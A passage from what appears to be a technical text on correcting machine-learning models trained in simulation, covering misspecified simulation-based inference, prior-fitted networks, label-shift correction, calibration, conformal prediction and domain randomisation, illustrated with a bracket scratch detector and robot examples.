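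The choice of summaries also affects which errors the alarm can detect. In a two-dimensional version of the measurement task, a network with only two summaries kept the information needed to estimate the means and discarded other information. As a result, it missed errors in the simulated noise, but those errors hardly affected its estimates. A network with four summaries detected the errors, but they also distorted its estimates more.

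Schmitt and colleagues also checked a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, and concluded from the case counts between 1 March and 21 April 2020 that it was well specified. That seems too strong, because they had only one time series to test. Their own power calculations show that with one series, the test has only a 63% chance of detecting that a model lacks the stage in which people carry the virus without symptoms. With five series, it detects the omission nearly every time.

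No test of this kind would help the robot with the slow arm, because these tests detect data that the simulator can't reproduce. The robot's 33 cm slide is a typical distance in the simulator, which can easily reproduce it with the wrong friction, so the summary looks normal.

### Repairs and what they cost

One fix is to model the difference between the simulator and reality. Ward and colleagues assume that each summary of the real data has an even chance of matching the simulator almost exactly, and otherwise differs by an amount drawn from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. They use MCMC to find simulated summaries that could plausibly have produced the real ones, run the ordinary NPE network on each, and average the resulting posteriors.

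The table gives their average squared errors on several tasks, each with 1,000 artificial observations that break one of the simulator's assumptions. On this scale, always guessing the average of the prior would give an error of about 1.

| Quantity to estimate | Ordinary NPE | NPE with the errors added to the simulator | Separate error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of noisy measurements | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
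| Infection rate in an epidemic | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Recovery rate in an epidemic | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Number of cells in a tumour model | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Number of tumour centres | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Cancer cells around each centre | 1.92 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The epidemic data differed from the simulations only in that 5% of weekend cases were reported on the following Monday. This made ordinary NPE slightly worse at estimating the infection rate than the prior alone. Adding the error model restored most of the accuracy. It also identified the problem by showing that the day-to-day correlation of cases did not match the simulator, while most other summaries did. In the last row, though, even NPE with the error model did worse than the prior.

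The method does lose a little precision when the simulator is right. Its posteriors are then slightly too wide and put slightly less probability on the true values than ordinary NPE does. It also needs a second network and an MCMC run for each observation. More importantly, the heavy tails are in the error model, so a summary that conflicts with the simulator loses its influence. This is right for weekend reporting delays, but it would be wrong if the odd summary were the first sign of something real that the simulator left out.

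*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) presents a method that learns the error model instead of fixing it in advance. One test combines a correct simulator with a wrong prior. The training simulations cover typical stars in our galaxy, but the observations come from a stream of unusually metal-poor stars. The paper reports that the method is robust to this mismatch, although wrong priors are not its main target.

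Another repair is to change the summaries by penalising those that increase the mismatch between real and simulated data, as Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023) do in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*. In the measurement task, the penalty would discourage the network from using the standard deviation. This does no harm, because the average contains all the information the network needs. But if the mismatched summary is also the informative one, the user has to accept either a bias or a wider posterior. Huang and colleagues report good results on real radio-propagation data, for which the simulator is known to be wrong, and no loss of accuracy when a simulator is right.

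For the slow arm, the engineers need a different kind of evidence, a few real cases in which they know the friction. They could measure it for some objects by tilting a board until each one slips. An object with friction 0.5 slides 33 cm in reality but 41 cm in the simulator, so comparing the two distances reveals the error.

Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general method, RoPE, in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes its two stages. First, RoPE runs the simulator with the true parameters of each real observation for which they are known, and trains the summary network to give similar summaries to the real and simulated versions. It then matches a batch of new real observations to new simulations using *optimal transport*,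 which matches two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The posterior for each real observation is a weighted average of the posteriors for the simulations matched to it.

One setting controls how widely RoPE spreads each match, and therefore how much precision it gives up. If it matched every real observation equally to all the simulations, the average would be the prior, which is safe but useless. The prior can also return if RoPE must use every simulation equally, because a batch of objects that all have friction 0.5 will then get estimates spread across the whole range from 0.4 to 0.8. A second setting relaxes this requirement for cases where the prior may be wrong. As *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out, RoPE works on a batch, so it doesn't suit a robot that needs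 an answer after each push.

Wehenkel and colleagues report that RoPE beat the alternatives on four synthetic tasks and two real ones with known answers. In a later comparison in *MA-SBI* (2026), which proposes a competing method, a version of RoPE with 500 known cases did worse than ordinary NPE on the five-parameter artificial problem. A classifier could tell RoPE's posterior samples from correct ones about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Increasing the batch from 12 observations to 200 reduced this only to 86%. The comparison covers a single artificial task, and because RoPE had no public code, it used a reconstruction based on the published description. Even so, the result is a reason to set aside some of the known cases to test whether the repair has worked.

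### Networks trained on synthetic tables

*Prior-fitted networks* (PFNs) apply the same approach to predicting entries in tables. Suppose the bracket plant has a table of several hundred brackets that lists, for each, the press temperature, the age of the die and whether the bracket was scratched. A conventional model would learn from this table alone. The developers of a PFN train it beforehand on millions of synthetic tables, hiding some outcomes in each and rewarding good predictions. The plant then gives the network its table and the details of a new bracket, and gets a prediction without further training.

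The network approximates

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where D is the table, x is the new bracket, y is its outcome and θ is the process that generates such tables. In words, it averages the predictions of all the processes in the prior, weighted by how well each one fits the table. The main difference from NPE is that θ stays hidden and the network predicts something that people can later observe.

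The best-known PFN is TabPFN. According to *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), it was originally trained on tables generated by randomly drawn neural networks and by simple structural causal models, in which some columns determine others through a chain of rules. This prior imitates features of real tables such as interactions between columns, noise that varies in size, and a mix of numbers and categories (*TabClustPFN*, 2026). The prior of a related network, TabICL, also includes rules that resemble decision trees (*When to Trust a PFN*, 2026). The prior is therefore an expectation about what kinds of rules connect the columns, and contains nothing specific to brackets.

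For some kinds of data, researchers change the prior instead of expecting real data to correct it. Medical studies, for instance, often lose track of patients before the outcome is known. *Survival In-Context* (2026) handles such data with a new prior that includes incomplete follow-up, and calls the prior a PFN's central modelling assumption.

In an exact calculation, a long enough table would override any prior that didn't exclude the true process. A PFN only approximates that calculation, and it learned to do so on synthetic tables. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites a 2023 theoretical result by Nagler that the network's architecture alone does not guarantee convergence to the right answer when the real task differs from the training tasks. The original TabPFN also worked reliably only on small tables, which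 limited how much real evidence it could use.

Even an exact calculation can favour the wrong rule if the prior links the distribution of the inputs to the rule behind the outcomes. Suppose there are two kinds of synthetic table. In one, temperatures are evenly spread and scratches become steadily more common as the press heats up. In the other, temperatures bunch together and scratches appear suddenly above a threshold. The plant's temperatures bunch together, but its scratches increase steadily. If a typical row's temperature is three times as probable under the threshold kind, and its outcome is twice as probable under the steady kind, then each such row multiplies the odds in favour of the threshold kind by 1.5, so the wrong rule becomes more probable as rows are added.

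*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) studies this kind of link. It proves that mixing several kinds of synthetic table, as TabPFN and TabICL do, creates such a link unless all the kinds share a prior over the columns or a prior over the rules for outcomes. It also proves that when the prior excludes the true process, the predictions can end up arbitrarily far from the best rule the prior allows, even with unlimited data. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how often real tables come close to it.

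As with the bracket detector, engineers can't just read the prior out of the weights. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) notes that early attempts to find such quantities inside TabPFN found encodings that did not carry over from one sample to another. But the plant has records of which past brackets had scratches, so engineers can easily test the network's behaviour. They can hide the outcomes of some real rows, give the network 50, 100, 200 and then 400 of the others, and compare its predictions each time with those of a conventional model fitted to the same rows. If the conventional model keeps improving while the PFN levels off at a lower accuracy, the real data are not overriding what the network learned from synthetic tables.

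## Correcting an over-confident classifier after training

Engineers who find that a classifier's prior is wrong can often correct its outputs instead of retraining it. Which correction they use depends on how much they know about the real data. At the bracket plant, the correction that needs the least data requires only one figure, the share of brackets on the line that are scratched.

### Replacing the class frequencies

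To replace the class frequencies built into the detector's scores, the engineers multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its real frequency to its training frequency, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · q(y)/p(y) ÷ Σ p(y′ | x) · q(y′)/p(y′)

As before, p refers to the renderings and q to the line, and the sum runs over all the classes. If half the brackets in the training set were scratched, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a much lower probability on a line where only 1% are scratched. The product for "scratched" is 0.90 × 0.01/0.50 = 0.018, and the product for "clean" is 0.10 × 0.99/0.50 = 0.198, so the corrected probability of a scratch is 0.018/0.216, or about 0.083. If a worn die were scratching one bracket in three, the corrected probability for the same picture would be 0.82. The likelihood ratio is 9 in both cases, so the difference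 comes entirely from the prior.

The correction also changes decisions. If the engineers reject every bracket that is more likely scratched than clean, a bracket now needs a raw score above 0.99, instead of 0.50, to be rejected. This prevents many false alarms but lets more scratched brackets through. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere observed the same trade-off in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) when they corrected image classifiers for strong label shift. Accuracy rose slightly, but average recall (the share of each class that the classifier recognises, averaged over the classes) fell considerably. They conclude that current ways of adapting a classifier to new class frequencies don't consistently improve it.

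That result depends partly on the cut-off. If shipping a scratched bracket costs 20 times as much as scrapping a clean one, the engineers should reject every bracket whose corrected probability of being scratched is above 1/21, or about 0.048. They would then reject the bracket at 0.083, even though it is probably clean.

### Estimating the real frequency without labels

If nobody knows how common scratches are, the engineers can estimate the share from unlabelled pictures. The difficulty is that they need the share to correct the scores, and the corrected scores to estimate the share. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, solved this with *expectation–maximisation* (EM), which alternates between the two:

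1. Start with the class frequencies of the training set.
2. Correct every score using the current frequencies.
3. Average the corrected scores, and use the averages as the new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

Suppose 20 out of 100 pictures have a score of 0.90 and the other 80 have a score of 0.10. The average score is 0.26, so the estimated share of scratched brackets falls from 50% to 26%. Correcting the scores for a share of 26% and averaging again gives 18%, the next round gives 15%, and the estimate settles at 12.5%. At that share, a picture with a raw score of 0.90 has a 56% chance of showing a scratch.

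An older method inverts the confusion matrix. If the detector rejects a share h of scratched brackets and a share a of clean ones, and the scratched share is s, it rejects r = hs + a(1 − s) of all brackets. Rearranging gives

s = (r − a) ÷ (h − a)

For a calibrated detector with only the two scores in the example, h is 0.90 and a is 0.10. It rejects 20% of the pictures, so s is 0.10/0.80, which is 12.5% again.

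The methods can disagree when the scores vary more. A confusion matrix treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same rejection, whereas EM uses the difference between them. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, attribute the confusion-matrix method's lower efficiency to this loss of information. Their conditions for EM to find the right frequencies include a calibrated classifier, which the confusion-matrix method doesn't need. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* proves that that method works even with a biased classifier if each class looks the same as in training, the training set includes every real class, and the matrix can be inverted. With two classes, the last condition means that h and a must differ.

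In one test, Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes, then applied them to data in which one class made up only 10%. EM estimated that class's share at 14.7%, and the confusion-matrix method estimated it at 18.1%. Correcting the scores with EM's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and using the true share would have raised it to 94.0%. On medical records about diabetes and liver disease, the EM correction raised accuracy from about 68% to about 76%. When the class frequencies had not changed, the correction made results slightly worse, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first testing whether the new frequencies fit the data significantly better than the old ones.

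Later comparisons confirm that EM depends on calibration. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang and colleagues tested EM on CIFAR-10 under strong shift, with 1,000 labelled images for calibration. Without calibration, EM's error was about three times that of a regularised confusion-matrix method. After vector scaling, which rescales each class's score and adds a constant to it, EM's error was less than half that of the regularised method. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports a similar advantage on 100 classes. Under strong shift, EM with vector scaling had a median squared error of about 0.09, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for the regularised method. Under mild shift, the two methods had similar errors.

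Zhang and colleagues' own method did even better when they combined it with this kind of calibration. Their method counts the most confident predictions first and uses those counts as the prior for the less certain pictures. This makes sense if confident predictions are nearly always right, but a detector that misses soft-edged scratches with 99% confidence would produce a prior that underestimates how common scratches are.

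### When real scratches look different

Both methods assume that each class looks the same in the simulation and on the line. When defects are rare, even small violations of this assumption cause large relative errors in the estimated share of defects. Suppose a detector rejects 90% of scratched renderings and 5% of clean ones, and then rejects 6% of the brackets on the line. The formula gives a scratched share of 0.01/0.85, or 1.2%. But if real reflections have raised the false-alarm rate to 5.5%, the correct share is 0.005/0.845, or 0.6%. If they have raised it to 6%, there may be no scratched brackets.

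Collecting more unlabelled pictures won't correct the first estimate. With 5,000 pictures, its 95% interval is roughly 0.4% to 2.0% from chance alone. With 500,000, the interval would be ten times narrower but still centred on 1.2%.

The gap is much larger for the bracket detector. It rejects 5.7% of the brackets on the line when 1% are scratched. On renderings, it rejected 96% of scratched brackets and 2% of unscratched ones, and estimating from those rates would put the scratched share on the line at 3.9%, almost four times too high. With that estimate as the prior, the picture with a score of 0.90 would get a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.083.

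*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes how methods for correcting priors may fail when the appearance of the classes changes as well as their frequency. It proposes dividing each class into subclasses and estimating how common each has become. This could help if the line produced more faint scratches and fewer deep ones, but only if the renderings had included both, because the method cannot add a kind of scratch that was never rendered.

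### Letting the network adapt itself

Unlabelled pictures can also be used to change the network itself, which is called *test-time adaptation*. The usual method reduces the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

With natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% clean has an entropy of 0.67 and one of 99% clean has an entropy of 0.06. An influential method called Tent lowers the entropy by adjusting a small set of numbers that rescale and shift the network's internal signals, in the hope that more confident predictions will also be more accurate.

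When this works, it corrects the classifier without labels, but the bracket at 60% shows how it can fail. The update pushes the prediction towards "clean" because the network's prediction already favoured it. This counts the network's prior twice, as people do in Fryer and colleagues' model.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) show both outcomes in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. They trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from other hospitals. They also adapted a network trained on ordinary photographs to foggy versions of similar photographs.

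| New images | Class | True share | Predicted before adapting | Predicted after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation nearly removed a mild bias at hospital 4. At hospital 5, the change in the images had moved more than half of the tumours to the "normal" side of the network's boundary before adaptation began. Tent-style updates leave that boundary where it is and pull similar images closer together, so the network came to classify the remaining tumours as normal too. In a separate case involving fog, the network labelled almost every photograph a geyser, presumably because fog resembled steam.

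*ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that a network can minimise entropy by giving the same confident answer to every input. *CAMA* (2026) proves that when a vision-language model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, reducing entropy further must increase that class's share of the predicted probability.

Proposed remedies reduce this danger without removing it. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adapts only on pictures with low entropy and favours updates that are stable under small changes to the network. Leaving out uncertain pictures prevents some bad updates, but the method would still adapt on a picture of a soft-edged scratch that the detector confidently calls clean. Nielen and colleagues divide each picture's influence by how often the network predicts its class, to stop a common class from taking over. They report that this prevented collapse and matched or beat other methods in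 their tests. But at the bracket plant it would give each rejected picture about 16 times the influence of an accepted one, and about 87% of the rejected brackets are clean, so it might make the detector more confident in its false alarms.

### Recalibrating with a few real labels

A modest number of real labels allows a more direct correction. *Temperature scaling* divides the network's score z for each class by the same number T:

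p = softmax(z / T)

Temperature scaling divides the detector's scores by a number T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The engineers choose the T that gives the true labels the highest probability on a set of labelled pictures. A value above 1 lowers the detector's confidence, and a value below 1 raises it.

Suppose the engineers weight their real pictures so that half show scratches, as in training. The detector is right on 95% of the pictures where it is 99% confident, and on 75% of those where it is 85% confident. A temperature of 1.56 corrects both confidence levels, turning 99% into 95% and 85% into 75%.

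Temperature scaling corrects the likelihood ratio implied by the detector's score, and reweighting corrects the prior. When half the training examples are scratched, a score of 0.99 implies a likelihood ratio of 99. If the real scratch rate is 1%, reweighting alone would turn that score into a probability of 50%. But the real likelihood ratio is only about 19, so the probability should be about 16%. The engineers therefore need to apply the temperature first and then adjust for the real class frequencies.

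Since T is a single number, a hundred or so labels can give a useful estimate of it. The ranking of the pictures still comes from training in simulation, and the real labels are used only to adjust the classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so it can't make the detector find scratches it currently misses. It also can't correct a bias towards one class, which is why the better EM results came from methods that add a constant for each class.

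Recalibrating with labels helps more than EM does, even when only the class frequencies have changed. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for whatever options a user supplies. EM needs the class frequencies from training, which are not known for Jev, so they substituted its average prediction on a separate set of texts. EM lowered Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, but had no clear effect on three other data sets. Recalibration with labels lowered the error much further.

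Without any real labels, engineers can only calibrate on data like the training data and hope that the result carries over. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested how well this works with 420 models on eight tasks. The shifts between training and test data were real, such as a new scanner or a different population of patients, though none was from renderings to photographs. For a single model, adding a few unrelated pictures (photographs of textures) to the calibration set helped most. Averaging several models also helped, and it worked better when each model was calibrated first, without the unrelated pictures. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

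More elaborate methods designed for distribution shift did not necessarily improve much on the simple ones. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. That trade-off would suit the bracket plant, which no longer needs to inspect renderings.

### Discounting simulated counts

Engineers sometimes want to combine simulated and real results to estimate a quantity. Suppose they have only 30 real scratched brackets, and the detector rejects 22 of them, or 73%. It also rejected 480 of 500 rendered ones, or 96%. Pooling the counts gives 95%, because most of the examples are renderings. The choice of 500 was also arbitrary, since the engineers could have rendered five million.

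Medical statisticians have the same problem when they add old trials to a new one. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for discounting old data, and both also apply to data from a simulator. A very large old data set can overwhelm a smaller current one, and researchers may have collected the two differently.

A *power prior* applies the discount by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

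prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

θ is the unknown quantity, L is the likelihood and π₀ is the prior before any data. The old data count in full at a₀ = 1 and not at all at a₀ = 0. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* adds that the tails of the prior get heavier as a₀ gets smaller. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows that, for yes-or-no results, this means multiplying the old counts by a₀. With a₀ = 0.1, the 500 renderings count as 50 brackets, 48 of them rejected.

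The engineers still have to choose a₀, a choice the same paper describes as important and potentially difficult. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* repeats its analysis with a₀ set to 0, 0.5 and 1 to see how much the conclusion depends on it. The engineers at the plant would do better to choose how many real brackets all the renderings together should count as, because a₀ = 0.5 means little when the number of renderings is unlimited.

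A fixed discount applies whether or not the real results agree with the simulation. With a *robust mixture prior*, the weight given to the simulation depends on that agreement. The engineers might give 90% of the prior weight to a curve based on the renderings and 10% to a flat curve, under which every detection rate is equally likely. Bayes' rule then shifts weight to whichever curve better predicted the real results. The table gives the estimated detection rate if the detector rejects 22 of the 30 real scratched brackets, or if it rejects 29.

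| Prior | Estimate after 22 of 30 | Estimate after 29 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Renderings at full weight | 95% | 96% |
| Renderings at one-tenth weight | 87% | 95% |
| No renderings | 72% | 94% |
| Mixture, 90% renderings and 10% flat | 72% | 96% |

After 22 rejections, the renderings' share of the mixture falls from 90% to about 1%, because that result is roughly 660 times more probable under the flat curve than under the renderings. After 29 rejections, the share instead rises to 99%. The mixture therefore gives the simulation heavy weight only when the two sources agree. Three or four real brackets would give little indication of whether they agree, and the answer would depend largely on the 90% that the engineers chose at the start.

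### Getting more from a labelled sample

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the detector's predictions on many unlabelled brackets to estimate a quantity such as the scratch rate, and uses a small labelled sample to remove their bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to calculate valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model that makes the predictions. For an average, the estimate is

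average prediction on unlabelled items + average of (truth − prediction) on labelled items

Suppose the detector rejects 5.7% of 50,000 unlabelled brackets. Inspectors then examine 1,000 other brackets chosen at random. The detector rejected 60 of these 1,000, but only 11 of the 1,000 have scratches. The estimated scratch rate is 5.7% + (1.1% − 6.0%), or 0.8%.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the detector is, but it may be imprecise. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) stress in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the basic method doesn't always improve on using the labelled data alone. It does worse with the bracket detector. If 1% of brackets are scratched, 1,000 labels alone give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Adding the detector's predictions widens it to about 1.4 points, because false alarms vary more from sample to sample than scratches do.

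*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies all the predictions by a weight λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ the predictions don't increase its variance. For the bracket detector, the best λ is about 0.13, which lowers the variance by only 9%. If the worn die were scratching one bracket in three, even the basic method would cut the variance nearly in half, so 1,000 labels with the predictions would give as precise an estimate as about 1,900 labels without them.

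With this method, the prior from simulation affects the width of the interval but not its centre. This requires a labelled sample that represents the line. If the inspectors examine only the brackets that the detector rejects, they never see the scratches it missed. Song and colleagues also warn against "double-dipping", or using the same labels to train the model and to correct it, which makes the model's errors look smaller than they are and the intervals too narrow.

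Prediction-powered inference lets the engineers estimate the overall scratch rate, but it doesn't determine whether a particular bracket is scratched. They can use this estimate in the reweighting formula instead of one that relies on simulated error rates.

### Fine-tuning on real examples

None of these corrections teaches the detector what a soft-edged scratch looks like. *Fine-tuning* can, because it changes the network's weights by continuing training on labelled real pictures. The balance between simulated and real data then depends on the number of real examples, the size of each update and when training stops. Engineers usually choose these three settings by testing the detector on real pictures held out of training.

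The number of labels needed varies widely. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels a fine-tuned text classifier, DeBERTa, needed to become more accurate than Jev, which used none. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 labels on hate speech, but 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests. On another set of requests, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set. A larger language model with a small trained add-on needed at most 100 labels on two of the five data sets. These figures come from text tasks and don't transfer directly to brackets, but they are a reason not to rely on any general rule about how many examples are enough.

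Fine-tuning can also make the detector over-confident about the few real scratches it has seen, so the engineers need to fit the temperature again afterwards using separate labelled pictures.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A detector can also *abstain* by passing a bracket to an inspector when its confidence is below a threshold. A threshold chosen in simulation corresponds to a different probability when the class frequencies change. If the engineers want at least 90% confidence before the machine scraps a bracket, a raw score of 0.90 is enough when half the brackets are scratched, but the score has to reach 0.9989 when only 1% are.

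In practice the damage may be smaller. Iqbal and colleagues simulated 2,000 changes in class frequency and compared Jev with a fine-tuned DeBERTa. On every data set, Jev's calibration error and the risk above its confidence threshold grew, on average, by at most one percentage point more than DeBERTa's. For the models they tested, these shifts mattered less than the existing calibration errors.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the chosen threshold with one that has a guarantee. It gives each picture a set of possible labels, and promises that the set will contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The simplest version works as follows:

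1. Take 99 labelled pictures that played no part in training.
2. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true label.
3. Sort these numbers and find the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new picture, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%.

A bracket that the detector rates 90% likely to be clean gets the set {clean}, while one rated 60% likely to be clean gets both labels and goes to an inspector. The guarantee holds because, if the new picture comes from the same population as the 99, its number is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, even if the detector's probabilities are badly wrong.

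That argument fails if the 99 pictures are renderings and the new one is real. Real scratches get lower scores for "scratched" than rendered ones, so their numbers tend to rank near the top, and the sets miss the true label more often than the guarantee allows. The output looks the same as before, so the loss of the guarantee is easy to overlook.

The guarantee is also an average over all brackets. When 1% are scratched, a detector that gives every bracket the set {clean} is right 99% of the time, though it misses every scratch. The engineers can avoid this by calculating separate thresholds for scratched and clean brackets, each using only brackets of that class. Each class then has its own 95% guarantee, which holds under label shift because it doesn't depend on how common the class is, but not if the appearance of scratches changes. To get a 95% guarantee for real scratches, the engineers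 need at least 19 real scratched brackets. With fewer, they would have to include "scratched" in every set.

### Choosing a correction

The table lists the corrections by the real data they need. It leaves out entropy minimisation because the engineers would need labels to check whether it had helped, and if they had labels, they could use safer methods.

| Real data available | Reasonable correction | Role left to the simulation |
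|---|---|---|
| The scratch rate only | Reweight the scores | Supplies all the likelihood ratios |
| Many unlabelled pictures | Estimate the scratch rate with EM or the confusion matrix, then reweight | Supplies the likelihood ratios and error rates, which must match the line |
| 20 to 50 labelled scratched brackets, and some clean ones | Estimate error rates with a mixture prior, and send doubtful brackets to an inspector using a threshold for each class | Adds precision to the error rates if the real counts agree with it |
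| A few hundred labelled brackets of both kinds | Fit a temperature and a constant for each class, then reweight | Ranks the pictures |
| A random labelled sample and many unlabelled pictures | Estimate the scratch rate with prediction-powered inference and a tuned λ | Narrows the interval, if the predictions are good enough |
| Several hundred to several thousand varied labelled brackets | Fine-tune, then recalibrate on brackets kept out of training | Provides the starting point |

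## Changing the simulator and the training mix

The corrections so far leave the simulator unchanged. Engineers who control it can also stop a narrow prior from forming by varying the simulated conditions and fitting them to measurements from the real machine. They can mix any real examples they have into the training data as well.

### Randomising the simulator

In *domain randomisation*, engineers draw new simulator settings for every training episode. Training then looks for the policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) with the best average result:

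choose π to maximise the average of J(π, ξ), with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here ξ stands for settings such as friction or the position of a lamp, J(π, ξ) is how well policy π performs under them, and p(ξ) is the distribution the engineers draw them from, which is a prior over simulator settings. A policy can fail under a setting with little effect on its average performance if the prior rarely produces that setting, and with no effect if the prior never does.

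*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomising every part of a simulator that has no basis in reality, and slightly randomising the parts that do. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) took the first half of this advice to an extreme. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from one webcam image, using only crude renderings. Every surface, including the robot and the floor, had a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern. The lighting was also random, up to ten other objects lay on the table, and the camera's position varied within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around its approximate real position. The renderings looked like no real table, but the only clues that stayed reliable across them were the object's shape and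 size, which also work in a photograph.

On 480 real images of eight geometric shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated training data. A robot that used the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many in heavy clutter. Tobin and colleagues tried six combinations of training settings and reported the best network, so the reported error is slightly too low if they chose that network by its results on the real images.

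They also removed one kind of variation at a time. Without random camera positions, the error on objects standing alone rose from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Without other objects in the training images, the error on lone objects hardly changed, but the error with other objects present rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Variety mattered more than quantity, since 1,000 training images worked about as well as 10,000 when there were 1,000 textures.

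Tobin and colleagues kept one setting fixed, the height of the simulated table, because a single image from an uncalibrated camera leaves an object's distance ambiguous. A detector trained this way would presumably misplace objects on a taller table.

At the bracket plant, randomly blurring the edges of the drawn scratches would stop the network from relying on crisp edges. The engineers could also paint smears of random colour over the simulated metal. These wouldn't look much like oil, but they would keep the network from learning that every bracket is clean and matt.

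### What engineers vary now

*Vision-language-action models* take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested training them with five kinds of variation: background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position. Individually, varying camera position and table height helped most on real robots, but varying all five together worked best.

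Changing the background in every frame, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by up to about 13%. This conflicts with the sensible rule in *Physical AI* that each setting should be redrawn on the timescale at which it really varies. Under that rule, an object's mass stays fixed within an episode, while sensor noise changes with every reading. The conflict may arise because the background carries no useful information, so constant changes help the network ignore it. Mass does matter, and a robot can only work it out if it stays the same for a while.

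Some settings also depend on each other. Static friction, which holds a resting object in place, should be at least as large as dynamic friction, which slows a sliding one. If engineers draw the two independently and raise the static value whenever it is too low, many pairs end up exactly equal. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) avoids this by drawing the dynamic value first, then the static value from the part of its range above it. The project randomised fewer settings than earlier work but over wider ranges, which made tuning easier. Randomising the motor gains brought no clear benefit. Policies trained with and without randomisation did about equally well in simulation, so testing there would not have shown whether randomisation was worthwhile.

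In 2018, Bharadhwaj and colleagues complained that engineers chose what to randomise, and by how much, through guesswork and extensive tuning. Some later methods set the ranges automatically, widening each range as the policy learns to handle it. *Physical AI* describes how OpenAI used this approach in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The hand solved cubes needing 15 face rotations in six of ten trials, and the hardest cubes, needing 26, in two of ten. Widening the ranges gradually also keeps training stable. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that large variations can make learning diverge, so its method starts widening the ranges only once the policy succeeds often enough.

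### When the range is wrong

A policy that has to work under very different conditions may choose actions that are safe under all of them but not good under any. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such a policy can be cautious even on an ordinary robot, and that implausible combinations of simulator settings can teach it to ignore differences that matter.

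*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.27 m/s with wide ones and 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones. Here, overly narrow ranges did more harm than overly wide ones, but three settings on one robot are too few to locate the best range.

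A range that excludes the real value is more dangerous. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives two examples from walking robots. If every simulated payload is heavier than the real one, the robot holds its body too high and can tip over. If every simulated floor has more grip than the real floor, the robot relies on traction it doesn't have, then slips and falls.

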